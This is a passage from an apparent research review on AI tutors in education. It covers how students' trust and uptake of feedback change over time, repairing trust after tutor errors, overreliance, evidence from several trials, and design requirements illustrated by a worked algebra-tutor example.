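An experiment outside education suggests that experience can fail to correct trust. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) asked 418 British adults to rate an AI's predictions about 15 skin lesions, without telling them which predictions were correct. They found no evidence that participants' trust became better calibrated as they worked through the cases. The set of cases people happened to see explained about 31% of the variation in how closely their ratings matched the AI's performance, while different introductions to the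 system added about 3%. A student whose first problems happen to suit the tutor could similarly form too high an opinion of it.

### A programming assistant over ten days

The model describes one learner, but within a class, trust can rise for some students and fall for others. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (Shah, Porter and colleagues, 2025) followed 71 advanced computer science students in California as they learned to use GitHub Copilot. The students rated their trust in it before and after an 80-minute lecture that included demonstrations and a small task. They then spent ten days adding a feature to a program of about 23,500 lines and answered a final survey.

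Copilot can suggest code as people type, but it is not a proactive tutor. Its purpose is to help them write programs, and it doesn't determine when a learner needs feedback.

| Change in trust that students reported | After the lecture | After the project |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | 49.3% | 39.4% |
| No change | 33.8% | 23.9% |
| Lower | 16.9% | 36.6% |

The final survey asked about change since the start of the project, so the 36.6% did not necessarily end up with less trust than they had before the lecture. Of the 35 students whose trust rose after the lecture, 17 reported a further rise after the project and 14 reported a fall. The class's average agreement with "Overall, I trust GitHub Copilot" rose only slightly, from 2.96 to 3.08 to 3.15 out of five, so the average alone does not show most of the change.

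Students often cited the accuracy of Copilot's code to explain why their trust had changed. Among those whose trust rose during the project, 57% mentioned correct code, and among those whose trust fell, 54% mentioned incorrect code. Many students whose trust fell also said that Copilot needs a competent programmer to finish or repair its work, but so did 29% of those whose trust rose. Learning where a tool fails can increase a student's trust in it, because she then knows when to check its work.

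The lecture was brief and its task small, so the project probably exposed students to more of Copilot's weaknesses. Shah and colleagues also warn that the instructor's introduction may have acted as an endorsement, although the instructor deliberately showed some of Copilot's mistakes. About half of the students had already used Copilot before the lecture. Most importantly, the study didn't compare students' trust with how well Copilot had worked for them, so it can't show whether either group's trust had become better calibrated.

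### A semester of feedback on essays

Karjus, Leoste and Õun (2026) collected judgements over a much longer period for *Student Evaluation of Repeated AI Feedback Across a Semester of Writing*. In a digital skills course at an Estonian university, 283 first-year humanities students each wrote up to 13 short essays about the weekly lectures. For each essay, they gave a chatbot of their choice a standard prompt, received a paragraph of feedback, and wrote a sentence or two about whether it was useful. The chatbots gave feedback only when prompted, and the course required students to prompt them.

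The researchers used GPT-5.4 to classify the 2,988 appraisals. It labelled 57% as helpful, 34% as mixed and 9% as unhelpful. Unhelpful judgements were more common late in the term. The share of students who mainly said the feedback gave them something to act on fell from 67% for the first essay to 43% for the last. Complaints that the AI had misread the essay or the task peaked at 19% for the twelfth essay.

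Novelty may have contributed. *Virtual Agent Tutors in Sheltered Workshops* (2025) cites a study in which interest in a task fell after only the second interaction with a chatbot. But an effect that fades so quickly should be strongest early in a term, so it doesn't explain why complaints about misreading peaked near the end. Habituation could continue for longer. *Does Personalized Nudging Wear Off?* (2026) describes it as a gradual loss of motivating force as people repeatedly encounter the same stimulus, and a student could well tire of paragraphs that always follow the same pattern.

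Harder tasks are another possible cause. In *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?*, Tompkins, Wasinger and colleagues (2026) studied 309 students in a 15-week cybersecurity course with a tutor that answered only when asked. Students valued being able to use it at any time but said it became less useful as the material got harder. In the Estonian course, the essays kept the same length and format, though later topics may have been harder to comment on.

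Students also showed signs of fatigue. Software for detecting AI-written text classified 8.5% of the first essays as likely AI-generated and 40.3% of the last. The software doesn't officially support Estonian, although it made no mistakes on a small test set of human-written and fully AI-generated texts. Students who use AI to write their essays have less reason to care about the feedback, and they may have used it for some of the appraisals as well.

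A more encouraging explanation is that students became better judges of feedback. Testing this would require checking whether the feedback they criticised was worse than the feedback they praised, which Karjus and colleagues did not do. They acknowledge that they can't rule out fatigue or dissatisfaction with the course. They improved the prompt after the fourth essay, which reduced complaints about generic advice, so the decline happened despite more specific feedback. ChatGPT, which most students used, switched to a newer model during the term.

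### Fairness, transparency and autonomy over time

Most repeated measurements concern trust or usefulness. An exception is Fu, Ouyang and Wu's *How trust prospectively predicts perceived fairness and learning motivation* (2026), which surveyed 450 undergraduates about AI teaching assistants three times over eight weeks. The researchers separated each student's usual level of trust from temporary changes around it, so they could test whether a student who trusted the AI more than usual in one survey rated it as fairer than usual four weeks later.

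On average, higher trust came before higher fairness ratings, and the reverse pattern was much weaker. Trust in the AI's ability was the best predictor of later fairness ratings. This suggests that students who think a tutor is competent interpret its ambiguous decisions more generously. If so, a tutor that performs well for most students could receive high fairness ratings while making more mistakes with some groups.

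The direction of cause is still uncertain, because a good grade might raise trust straight away and fairness ratings later. Part of the trust questionnaire also covered integrity, which overlaps with fairness, though this is less of a problem for the result on ability.

Worries about fairness may also return after they have faded. *From "usefulness" to "dependence"* (Zhang, 2026) surveyed 524 Chinese university students four times over 18 months about generative AI in general. Trust fell, levelled off, then rose above its starting level. Concerns about technical performance and data handling fell throughout, but ethical concerns, including academic integrity and fairness, fell at first and later rose sharply. A study that ended after six months would have recorded only the declines. However, nearly all the students were women in the humanities and social sciences, and the tools and university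 rules changed a great deal during the study.

The closest evidence on transparency is Shah and colleagues' survey, which asked students whether they understood Copilot well enough to know how it would behave. Agreement rose from 2.59 to 3.58 after the lecture and was 3.83 after the project. This measures how well students felt they understood the tool, which may differ from how well they could predict its errors. The closest evidence on autonomy is Dai and colleagues' five-week trials, which measured self-management rather than a sense of control.

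No study has followed proactive tutors for weeks and repeatedly asked learners about autonomy, transparency, fairness or trust. The 74-day trial of IntelliEye mainly tracked use. *Having Lunch Now* (2025) tested an agent that contacted 12 graduate students about their daily plans without being asked, and reports that the study was too short to show how trust or engagement develops.

### Repairing trust after an error

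Every tutor that people use for long will make mistakes, so how it responds to those mistakes is part of its record. If it misreads the algebra student's plus sign and she points this out, it can apologise, correct the mistake or do both.

*How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025), an analysis of undergraduates' chat logs, found that students tended to keep using ChatGPT when it admitted an error and corrected it, and to leave when it never fixed a failure. When it admitted an error without correcting it, students had to fix the problem themselves, and some of its apologies were reflexive and repeated. This doesn't prove that corrections kept students there, because students who stay longer also have more chances to receive one. Continued use is also weak evidence of trust, as the interviews by Pal and colleagues showed.

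The kind of error affects how people react. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), people responded to chatbots' apologies for different mistakes. After the chatbot had made something up, 17.5% of responses expressed a loss of trust, and another 20.1% said trust would depend on the chatbot's future performance. After an ordinary factual error, the figures were 9.2% and 11.8%. A tutor that invents an error in correct work may therefore have more trust to rebuild than one that makes an arithmetic slip, though the study's participants weren't learning from a tutor.

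Evidence on what an apology should contain is mixed. *AI Apology* (2024), a review, found some support for explaining what went wrong, but it cites a study in which an explanation restored less trust than a commitment to change. Such a commitment is honest only if the software will behave differently. For example, after misreading a plus sign, the tutor could start asking the algebra student to confirm unclear signs before it comments on them.

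Repairing trust can also lead to overtrust. In the earlier illustration, the tutor was right 60% of the time, but the learner double-counted four bad messages and estimated its accuracy at 0.53. If apologies led her to count each of those messages only once, her estimate would rise to 0.67, moving her from undertrust to overtrust even though the tutor was no more accurate. Developers should therefore judge a repair by whether the student forgives the tutor's mistake and whether she checks the next doubtful comment.

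Students can't complain about errors they haven't noticed. If developers discover that the tutor misread a batch of pages, the tutor should tell the affected students which comments were wrong, even though this will probably lower their trust.

### A study that could separate the explanations

A 12-week trial could distinguish most of the explanations for changing trust. Researchers would randomly assign classes to one of three groups. The early-start group would get unrequested feedback from week 1, the late-start group would get it from week 7, and the request-only group would never get it. Before week 7, the late-start group would get feedback only on request. All groups would use the same tutor, and its model, prompts and rules for speaking would stay fixed for the whole term.

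The important comparison is in week 7, when the early-start and late-start groups would be doing the same assignments but unrequested messages would be new only to the late-start group. If the early-start group trusted the tutor less, difficult work or end-of-term fatigue alone couldn't explain it. Ratings from the request-only group would show how opinions of the tutor change over a term without unrequested messages.

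Researchers could distinguish fading novelty from learning by regularly showing students a short set of tutor comments, some right and some wrong, and asking which they would follow. Suppose students would follow 80% of the right comments and 60% of the wrong ones in week 1. If they have lost interest by week 12, they might follow 60% and 40%, still a gap of 20 points. If they have learned to judge the tutor, they might follow 80% and 30%, a gap of 50 points. An average trust rating could fall in both cases, so it might not distinguish them. The researchers would need to use ungraded exercises and explain the wrong comments afterwards.

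Dropout could distort the results considerably. If 60 students rate their trust at 5 and 40 rate it at 2, the average is 3.8, but it rises to about 4.6 if 30 of the students who gave a 2 leave. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) has a related problem. It reports that the share of people using AI daily rose from 52.4% to 95.7% over three surveys, but the surveys had 21, 36 and 23 participants, with some people leaving and others joining. The increase could reflect new habits, different people or both.

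The trial should therefore keep surveying students who switch the messages off, and pay them for answering questions rather than for using the tutor. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) is a useful precedent. It gave both groups a daily activity, either a chatbot or word games, and checked whether more people dropped out of one group than the other. Four weeks after the study ended, 65 of the 78 people in the chatbot group and 65 of the 77 in the word-game group answered a follow-up survey. Of those who answered, only 22% of the chatbot group reported using the chatbot after the study, while 62% of the word-game group had continued playing.

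Students should answer the same short questions about control, explanations, fairness and trust every few weeks. Asking too often could make students think more critically about the tutor, so some classes should answer only at the beginning and end. When the tutor makes a real mistake, the software could randomly choose between a plain correction and a correction with an apology, to test how well each repairs trust under ordinary conditions. After week 12, students in all three groups could choose whether to receive unrequested messages, and the researchers could check a month later who had left them on.

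## What learners do with the feedback

A student can trust a tutor and still do nothing with its messages. To benefit from a message in the long run, she has to notice it, understand it, judge whether it is right, act on it, and later solve a similar problem without it. If 80% of the students who reached each step completed it, about 33% (0.8⁵) would complete all five.

Suppose the tutor asks the algebra student to check the sign in line 2. She might miss the message because she is looking at her page. She might read it but check the wrong sign, since her line, 5 − 2x − 6 = 1, contains two minus signs. She might find the right one but decide that the tutor is mistaken. If she accepts the correction, she might change −6 to +6 but not redo the lines below, so her answer stays wrong. And a week later she might make the same mistake by expanding 7 − 3(x − 4) as 7 − 3x − 12.

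Students can also skip stages. A student who changes the sign only because the tutor mentioned it has acted on the feedback without judging it, but her corrected page looks the same as that of a student who worked out why the sign was wrong.

### Noticing, understanding and judging

Some students never see any feedback. *Access is Not Enough*, by Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, reports two randomised trials that assigned elementary school students to use an AI literacy platform either alone or with an adult whose job was to keep them engaged rather than to teach. Nearly half of the students assigned to work alone never used the platform, even though they had session time set aside for it. A proactive tutor can't reach students who don't open the program. Even with the program open, students in Pu and colleagues' programming study ignored or missed about a third of the interventions.

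Students find a message harder to understand when it leaves the thinking to them. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026), a randomised trial in a large undergraduate course, used a rubric to rate comments partly on whether students could tell what to do next. The question "How do you calculate the tax revenue the government generates?" failed this criterion because students might not know how to respond. A tutor that asks questions to avoid giving away answers risks confusing students in this way with every message.

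Students may understand a message and still reject it, sometimes rightly. Stanford SCALE Initiative's *AI Tutors Not Yet a Replacement for Humans, Research Says* quotes a mother whose children tried Amira, a reading tutor that steps in unasked. She thought it "got hung up on all the wrong things" with one child, and her son refused to use it. This is one family's experience, but it illustrates why low uptake isn't always a failure. If a fifth of a tutor's messages are wrong, for example, students shouldn't follow all of them.

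### Which workflow led students to act

The largest study of this question, *Making AI-Generated Feedback Matter* (Alsaiari, Lodge and colleagues, 2026), compared three ways of presenting AI feedback to 13,037 students at an Australian university. It used records from RiPPLE, a platform where students write study resources, such as multiple-choice questions, for their classmates. The data covered 51,296 resources from 70 course offerings. Students drafted a resource, had access to some form of AI support, rated their confidence in their work and submitted it for other students to judge.

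In the first half of 2025, students received what the researchers call directed feedback, a fixed list of strengths and suggestions that they could read but not discuss. In the second half, feedback was self-directed, and students got comments only if they opened an AI assistant and asked for help. In early 2026, students received enacted feedback. They again got strengths and suggestions, but the platform prompted them to select the suggestions they wanted to pursue and then discuss those with the AI. They could skip both steps.

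| Estimate for each resource | Directed | Self-directed | Enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the student edited it after the AI support | 14.1% | 0.1% | 26.2% |
| Number of edits | 0.24 | 0.003 | 0.60 |
| Student's confidence, out of 5 | 4.13 | 4.03 | 4.20 |
| Classmates' rating, out of 5 | 4.19 | 4.24 | 4.33 |

The enacted workflow led to the most action, but the median number of edits was still zero in all three groups. With directed feedback, 78.6% of moves from the comments went straight to the confidence rating. With enacted feedback, students selected at least one suggestion for 63.0% of resources but edited only 28.9%, so for at least a third of resources they selected a suggestion and then made no edits. The logs don't record why, but some students may have run out of time, and others may have discussed a suggestion and decided against it.

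Like any reactive tutor, the optional assistant depended on students to ask for help, and it failed at an earlier stage because they didn't open it for 99% of resources.

The gap between directed and enacted feedback is probably smaller than it looks in the table. For directed feedback, Alsaiari and colleagues counted only edits made immediately after the comments, while for enacted feedback they counted any later edit. They also didn't assign students to workflows at random. Each workflow ran in its own semester, and the enacted one used GPT-5 mini instead of GPT-4o mini, so better comments could explain some of the extra editing.

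Classmates' ratings give a rough idea of how much the semesters differed for other reasons. Resources from the self-directed semester scored 0.05 points higher than those from the directed semester, although almost nobody in the self-directed semester used the AI. Resources from the enacted semester scored 0.08 points higher than those from the self-directed one, which isn't a much larger difference. The evidence that the enacted workflow led to more editing is therefore stronger than the evidence that it produced better work.

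None of the three workflows was proactive like the calculus tutor, which watched students write and chose when to interrupt. But a proactive tutor could borrow the selection step. It could mark two lines of the algebra student's page and ask which one she wants to look at, so she has to make a judgement before getting an explanation.

### Directions, questions or both

What the feedback asks students to do may also affect whether they act on it. *Directive, Metacognitive or a Blend of Both?* (Alsaiari, Baghaei and colleagues, 2025), an earlier RiPPLE study, randomly assigned 329 students in a design and programming course to one of three kinds of AI feedback for a 12-week semester. Directive feedback told students what to change. Metacognitive feedback used questions to prompt them to think about their own work. Hybrid feedback did both.

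The researchers illustrate the difference with a multiple-choice question about web design. The directive comments gave the student a more believable wrong answer to use. The metacognitive comments asked whether all the wrong answers belonged to the same category or one stood out. A student can follow the directive comment by copying a sentence, but to follow the metacognitive one she has to find the odd answer herself.

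Students who got hybrid feedback made the most revisions, but confidence was high in all three groups, and the finished resources were similar in quality. Perhaps most drafts were already good enough that further changes made little difference to their ratings. The trial compared engagement, confidence and the quality of work that students had revised with feedback, so we can't tell from it which kind of feedback taught them to write better questions on their own.

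### Better revisions and later work without AI

In *Human-centered GenAI feedback design in higher education*, Ates (2026) randomly assigned 48 sections of first-year biology, chemistry and physics courses at four universities to four kinds of feedback. Three times over several weeks, the 1,176 students in the analysis wrote a short scientific argument, received feedback on it and revised it. When students later took a test without AI, the ranking of the four kinds of feedback changed.

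One group got comments from two classmates. Another got comments from a GPT-5 system, which could point out unsupported claims and suggest changes but not rewrite the text. A "reflective" group had to evaluate their own drafts before seeing the AI's comments. A "hybrid" group evaluated their own drafts, got comments from classmates and then from the AI, and wrote a short memo explaining which suggestions they had accepted, changed or rejected.

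About two weeks after the last round, students wrote an argument on a new topic under supervision, without AI or internet access. Graders scored the work from 4 to 16.

| Feedback | Average improvement from draft to revision | Average score on the later task without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Classmates | 2.84 | 11.82 |
| AI | 3.41 | 11.46 |
| Self-evaluation, then AI | 4.07 | 12.61 |
| Self-evaluation, classmates, then AI | 4.31 | 12.88 |

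Students who went straight to the AI's comments improved their drafts more than those who got comments from classmates. They did slightly worse on a later task, though that difference wasn't statistically significant. A university that looked only at revisions would have missed this and concluded that AI feedback was better than peer feedback.

Both groups that evaluated their own work first scored significantly higher on the later task than the group that went straight to the AI, by 1.15 and 1.42 points. Ates found that these groups also used the feedback more, based on a combined measure of the time students spent reading comments, the reasons they gave for their changes, and how closely their revisions matched the advice. In interviews, students said that evaluating their work first helped them treat the AI's comments as something to compare with their own view.

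But the reflective and hybrid groups also did more work, so they may have learned more because they spent longer thinking about their arguments, whatever the AI told them. A comparison group given AI feedback and a different exercise of the same length would help separate these explanations. The students who gave each other feedback also practised judging arguments, which might be why they kept up with the AI group on the later task even though their revisions had improved less.

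An exploratory analysis suggested that going straight to the AI disadvantaged students more if they started out less skilled at using feedback. If that result holds up, the students who most need a tutor's help are also the most likely to follow it without learning from it. This is a particular concern for proactive feedback, because a tutor that comments while a student is still working may assess the work before she has assessed it herself. In this trial, the comments always came after a finished draft, as a fixed step in the course.

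### Getting answers, checking work and switching off

Appropriation is how learners adapt a tool to their own purposes over time, including in ways its designers did not intend. The most familiar example is using a tutor to get answers. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, reports an experiment with about 1,000 high school students. This is the source of the 17% drop in unassisted exam scores that Qadir and Mumtaz recount. The drop occurred with an ordinary chatbot, and adding safeguards essentially eliminated the harm. Axios' *Findings from new AI tutor study could shape Bay Area classrooms* (2024) reported that students were likely to copy and paste answers, which would explain the drop.

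This is overreliance, in which a learner depends on a tool more than is good for her. It can happen even when the tool is right. If the tutor writes +6 for the algebra student and she copies it, every line of her work may be correct, but she may still not know how to expand the bracket.

Access to AI doesn't always have this effect. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay with or without AI, then took a test without it. Students who had used AI scored higher, and a smaller advantage remained a week later. The advantage lasted among students who used the AI as a tutor and faded among those who had it write for them. However, access to AI was randomly assigned, while students chose how to use it. Those who had it explain things may already have been more interested in the topic,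 so we can't tell how much of the lasting benefit came from the way they used it.

Limiting access to prevent overreliance can also backfire. *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) reports an experiment with 334 university students preparing for an exam. Access to an AI tutor raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations, and students who could use the tutor throughout did significantly better than those who first had to read on their own. This seems to conflict with Ates's finding that students benefited from doing some work before seeing the AI's comments, but Ates's students were judging a draft they had already written, while these students were trying to understand a textbook. Students who get stuck early in a textbook may gain little from waiting for help.

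Learners may also appropriate the tutor by using it only as a checker. The algebra student might work quickly and carelessly because she expects a message if anything is wrong. She still practises algebra, but she may stop checking her answer by substituting it into the original equation, which she will need to do in an exam. A proactive tutor makes this habit especially easy because she doesn't have to ask for the check. The tutor could delay its message until she has checked her own answer, which would preserve her practice in checking, though she would spend longer working with the wrong number.

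Students can also switch a tutor off, as many did with IntelliEye and with the restrictions in the study that Hou and colleagues cite. This may be sensible if the student is managing well or the messages are poor, but it can also be a way to avoid effort. A teacher can't tell which from the setting alone, so comparing the student's independent work before and after the change would be more useful.

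### The Maryland trial

In October 2026, Liu, Sweet and colleagues at the University of Maryland released a trial in which giving students an AI tutor appeared to lower their grades. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* covered 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors during the autumn 2025 semester. The researchers randomly assigned half of the instructors to add the tutor to their course pages, and the rest taught without it. The tutor used GPT-4o and drew on course materials the instructor selected.

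The University of Maryland's *Fall 2025 AI Research Study* page describes this tutor as a chatbot that answers students' questions. The trial is therefore evidence about offering students a tutor they can consult, and it doesn't test unrequested feedback.

In comparisons between sections of the same course, access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations and recorded participation on the course platform, including discussion posts, assignments and quizzes, by 0.90 standard deviations. Across all courses, grades fell by 0.29 standard deviations, a result that was statistically significant only by a looser standard. Homework scores didn't improve. The estimated fall in grades was more than twice as large for students who were the first in their family to attend college.

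*AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* (Bartanen, 2026) argues that these effects are too large to believe given how little students used the tutor. Only about 15% of the students with access used it, and about 40% of those had just one session. Most instructors left it in its default mode, which gave direct answers. Only two ended the term with the mode that guides students towards an answer, so Bartanen also questions whether "tutoring" is the right word.

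A rough calculation supports the first objection. If the tutor affected only the students who used it, and 15% of students in the same-course sections did, users' grades would have had to fall by 0.37/0.15, or about 2.5 standard deviations, to produce the average drop. Their participation would have had to fall by six standard deviations. A few short conversations with a chatbot are very unlikely to cause drops that large.

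If the effects are real, most of them must have reached students in some other way. *Students Got an AI Tutor Built for Their Class*, a pseudonymous newsletter post (L O L G O P, 2026), reports that grades also fell among students who never used the tutor, and suggests that the tutor's presence made AI use seem more acceptable. Students might then have turned to other chatbots for their coursework. According to Bartanen, Liu and colleagues wrote that readers should take the wider AI environment into account.

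Chance differences between instructors could also be the explanation. An instructor who grades strictly or sets few online activities lowers the figures for a whole class, and with only 15 instructors in each group, a few such instructors could noticeably affect the results. Statistical tests allow for some of this variation, but they are less reliable with so few instructors.

Liu and colleagues do not appear to have replied publicly to Bartanen. Their October working paper is titled *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*. A newer conference version refers to "access" to a tutor and includes the weaker result for all courses in its abstract. The newer wording describes the experiment better, though the change may be unrelated to the critique. *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* (Palmer, 2026) reports that the university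 is still holding off on a wider release.

The records of students' requests are less open to dispute. Of these requests, 73.8% were for information, explanations or solutions, 11.3% concerned practice and test preparation, and only 0.7% were for feedback on the student's own work. An optional chatbot may therefore give students very little feedback, even if its comments would be excellent.

Other chatbots contact students first. Campus Technology's *Virtual TA Boosts Student Success at Georgia State University* (2022) describes a randomised trial in a government course in which a chatbot sent students reminders, practice quizzes and feedback on their progress. Academic success improved significantly. But the messages combined several kinds of support, and a deadline reminder can raise a student's grade without improving their understanding of the subject. The result is therefore stronger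 evidence for contacting students unprompted than for commenting on their work in progress.

### Why ratings, use and better work are not enough

Learners may rate feedback highly because it is pleasant to receive. In the 329-student trial, all three groups were similarly confident even though they revised their work to different extents. Confidence can also be misplaced. After correcting her page with the tutor's help, the algebra student may feel sure that she understands brackets because the answer is now right.

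Frequent use is hard to interpret because students decide how much to use a tool. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a study of Goblins, an AI mathematics tutor, in a school district with 6,000 middle school students. Those who solved at least two problems a week with it scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on a year-end test than similar students who used it less or not at all. But they may have been more motivated, and so might have done just as well without it. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial of GenAI Tutors on Student Learning*, students with a tutor in a marketing course did no better than those without one, and how often they used it made no difference to their results.

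Less activity can be a good sign. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* reports a randomised experiment with more than 6,000 middle school students. Those who had AI support attempted fewer mathematics questions but got more of the attempted ones right, so a school that judged by completed questions would have rated the AI version as worse. Students without AI saw a worked solution after a mistake, which they could skim before moving on. According to FutureEd's *From the Field*, the researchers think the AI helped by taking students through the error step by step.

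Improvements in assisted work may not carry over to work without help, as in Bastani and colleagues' experiment and Ates's trial, and students' own accounts don't establish whether they do. In *Lessons from Real-World Deployment of a Cognition-Preserving Writing Tool* (2026), one student described using earlier feedback to anticipate what needed revising before the tool pointed it out. Tutors should help students do this, but the deployment lasted only a week, and the researchers treat such comments as signs of short-term awareness rather than lasting learning.

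Better evidence comes from tests that students take without AI after random assignment. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) involved 7,200 students in 55 classes, and its analysis of learning excluded classes that allowed AI help in exams. Instructors designed tools for their own courses, and overall the students learned more. This result should be weighed against that of the Maryland trial. However, the instructors built many different tools, so we can't tell from the overall gain whether unrequested feedback contributed to it.

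Researchers could test whether students learn from unrequested feedback by randomising which errors a proactive tutor mentions. Half of the students would get unrequested messages about sign errors but not about fractions, and the other half would get the reverse. Everyone could still ask for help with both. A week later, all the students, including those who had ignored the messages or switched them off, would solve new problems of both kinds without the tutor. Both groups would have had the same tutor and a similar number of interruptions, so a general liking for the software couldn't explain a difference between the skills.

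The researchers would also record what happened at each earlier stage. Suppose 80% of students correct a sign error after a message and 40% correct it without one, but a week later 60% of both groups can expand a new bracket. The messages would have helped students correct the original error without improving their algebra a week later. If the later figures were 75% with messages and 60% without, the messages would have taught something. The researchers could still ask the 25% who received messages but couldn't expand the new bracket to explain their working. This would help show which students never understood the message and need a clearer one, and which understood it but forgot and need more practice.

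## Design requirements and legal rules

Knowing that students misunderstood a message only helps if someone rewrites it and tests the new version. Human-centred design makes this routine by having the people who will use a product help decide what it should do, try it under ordinary conditions and keep influencing it after release.

### Designing with learners and teachers

The choice of participants affects whom the tutor serves. Lindsay, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Responsible Development of Automated Student Feedback with Generative AI* that automated feedback has mostly suited the median student. A lecturer who prepares comments for the five most common errors on one question must cover 2⁵ = 32 combinations, and students with rarer errors still get a default reply. Language models can respond to any answer, but Lindsay and colleagues expect that a model trained on course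 materials and experts' ratings would still work best for typical students. Developers therefore need to deliberately recruit learners with unusual needs. For example, the autistic student in Han and colleagues' study saw a problem with facial sensing that other participants could easily have missed.

Teachers and learners also notice different things. In *Reducing Barriers to Academic Support*, Gray and Hobbs (2026) developed Beacon, a chatbot that answers programming students' questions from approved course materials. They ran a pilot, revised the design, and evaluated it through questionnaires and interviews with students and staff. Students liked getting explanations in steps and pseudocode (a plain-language outline of a program) rather than finished solutions. They also identified tensions that no single group could settle, such as how to make help easy to get while still requiring some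 effort. Beacon does not give unrequested feedback. The findings are also opinions, so they are a guide to what people want from a tutor but not to how much it teaches.

Tests in real classes expose problems that designers don't anticipate. Feng and colleagues learned only from students doing real homework that a correct solution is useless if it uses methods from a later school year. Trials of a proactive tutor need to include noisy rooms, poor handwriting and the week before an exam.

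Developers have to keep revising the tutor after release because it can change even when they do nothing. In the Estonian writing course, ChatGPT switched to a newer model during the term. Developers can keep a fixed set of pages, some with errors and some without, and run the tutor on all of them whenever the model or prompt changes. If the new version catches more errors but also flags twice as many correct lines, they can raise its threshold for giving feedback before students use it. This test measures only accuracy. Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, found that research at two AI ethics conferences often favoured technical precision over social considerations, so developers should also keep asking students and teachers about the tutor.

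### Nine requirements and their evidence

The table turns the findings on proactive and reactive tutors into requirements that a school could verify before buying a tutor. A school can easily check whether one tap dismisses a message, but a general requirement such as "respect the learner's autonomy" is hard to check.

| Requirement | How to check it | Main evidence | What the evidence rests on |
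|---|---|---|---|
| Graduated help | The tutor never gives a worked step before a hint on the same error | Ueno and Miyazawa's students learned most from help that gave them about a 50% chance of success | Learning outcomes |
| Control over timing | The learner can choose messages after each line, after each problem or only on request | People who set an AI's timer felt about as much in control as people who requested help | Stated preference (ratings of control) |
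| A way to decline | One tap dismisses a message, and it doesn't return before the end of the problem | Half of 885 students switched off a tutor's restrictions once they could | Observed behaviour |
| Minimal data | The developer can name a decision that depends on each signal the tutor collects | 74.5% of Chinese students would share solution steps, and 34.8% would share attention data | Stated preference |
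| A reason for each message | The stated reason matches the trigger in the log | Students who saw explanations automatically made 70% of the possible improvement, compared with 20% | Learning outcomes |
| Correction of the learner model | The learner can dispute an estimate and get a short problem that tests it | Students in the ChatWise workshop wanted to correct the software's assumptions | Stated preference |
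| Group error audits | Someone compares missed errors and needless messages between groups each term | Language models changed their feedback when researchers changed the description of the student | Observed behaviour, but of the software |
| Teacher override | A teacher can stop messages, change the level of help and correct a record | German students generally preferred a teacher's help to an AI's | Stated preference |
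| Fading support | The tutor sends fewer messages per error as the learner catches more errors alone | An ordinary chatbot harmed later exam scores, and safeguards essentially removed the harm | Learning outcomes, indirectly |

Only three of the nine requirements rest on evidence about learning outcomes, and that evidence is also thin. The result on explanations comes from 36 students chosen for particular traits. The safeguards in Bastani and colleagues' experiment limited what a chatbot revealed but did not withdraw help over time. Hou and colleagues' programming tutor did withdraw help, but its advantage was that students were less frustrated. A trial that gradually reduces unrequested messages for one group but not for another would be a better test.

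Some requirements are justified even if they don't raise test scores. For example, a school can limit data collection because students are entitled to privacy. Evidence of what people say they prefer is reasonable support for that kind of rule, but much weaker support for a claim that a feature teaches. A developer who advertises an editable learner model as a learning aid should therefore have results from a test of whether it improves learning.

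### One message from trigger to audit log

The algebra student's sign error can show how the requirements fit together. The numbers below are invented. The tutor uses the earlier threshold for speaking, C/(B + C), where B is the benefit of needed help and C is the harm of a needless interruption.

She has chosen to get messages after each finished line, with the location of an error but no correction. A phone camera points at her page, and the tutor collects nothing else about her. When she finishes line 2, the software finds that it doesn't follow from line 1. It puts the probability that she really wrote −6 at 0.9. She has made five sign errors before and caught two of them without help, so it puts the probability that she will miss this one at 3/5, or 0.6. The probability that she needs help is therefore 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. With B = 3 and C = 2, the threshold is 0.40, and the tutor sends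 a message:

> AI feedback: Could you check the signs in line 2? You're seeing this because you've just finished the line.

The message has three buttons below it, labelled "Show me why", "Not now" and "My line is right". The student presses "Not now" because she wants to finish the problem first. The message disappears, and the tutor doesn't ask her for a reason.

She reaches x = −1. At the end of every problem, the tutor suggests checking the answer by putting it into the original equation. She gets 13 instead of 1, goes back to line 2, changes −6 to +6 and finds x = 5.

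In response to the refusal, the tutor raises C from 2 to 4 for messages in the middle of a problem, which raises the threshold to 4/7, or about 0.57. Her probability of needing help is still 0.54, so after the next similar error the tutor will wait until the end of the problem. It also records this error as corrected after a message rather than caught alone, because the message had already shown her where to look.

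The next sign error will be more informative because the tutor will stay silent. If she catches it, she will have caught three of six, and her probability of needing help will fall to 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. If she misses it, the probability will rise to 0.9 × 4/6 = 0.60, which is above the new threshold. In that case, the tutor should ask at the end of the problem whether she wants messages after each line again, because resuming them automatically would override her refusal.

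| Stage | What the student sees | What the teacher sees | What the auditor sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Nothing | Nothing | Time, software version, reading of the sign (0.9), estimated need (0.54), threshold (0.40) |
| Message | The request to check line 2, with its reason | Nothing | The exact wording and the level of help |
| Refusal | The message disappears | Nothing | "Not now", after 4 seconds |
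| End of problem | The suggestion to substitute her answer | Nothing | Error corrected after a message |
| Afterwards | A note that messages will now wait until the end, with a button to undo this | A weekly summary saying she is practising brackets and corrects most sign errors | C raised from 2 to 4, and the reason |

The teacher gets no live alert and doesn't learn about individual refusals, since students may stop declining messages if they think a teacher is counting. If the student kept declining help and leaving errors uncorrected, the teacher would see in the summary that the student might want help with brackets. The teacher could then talk to her or set the tutor to give more help. The teacher can stop all messages during Friday's quiz, and the log would record who stopped them.

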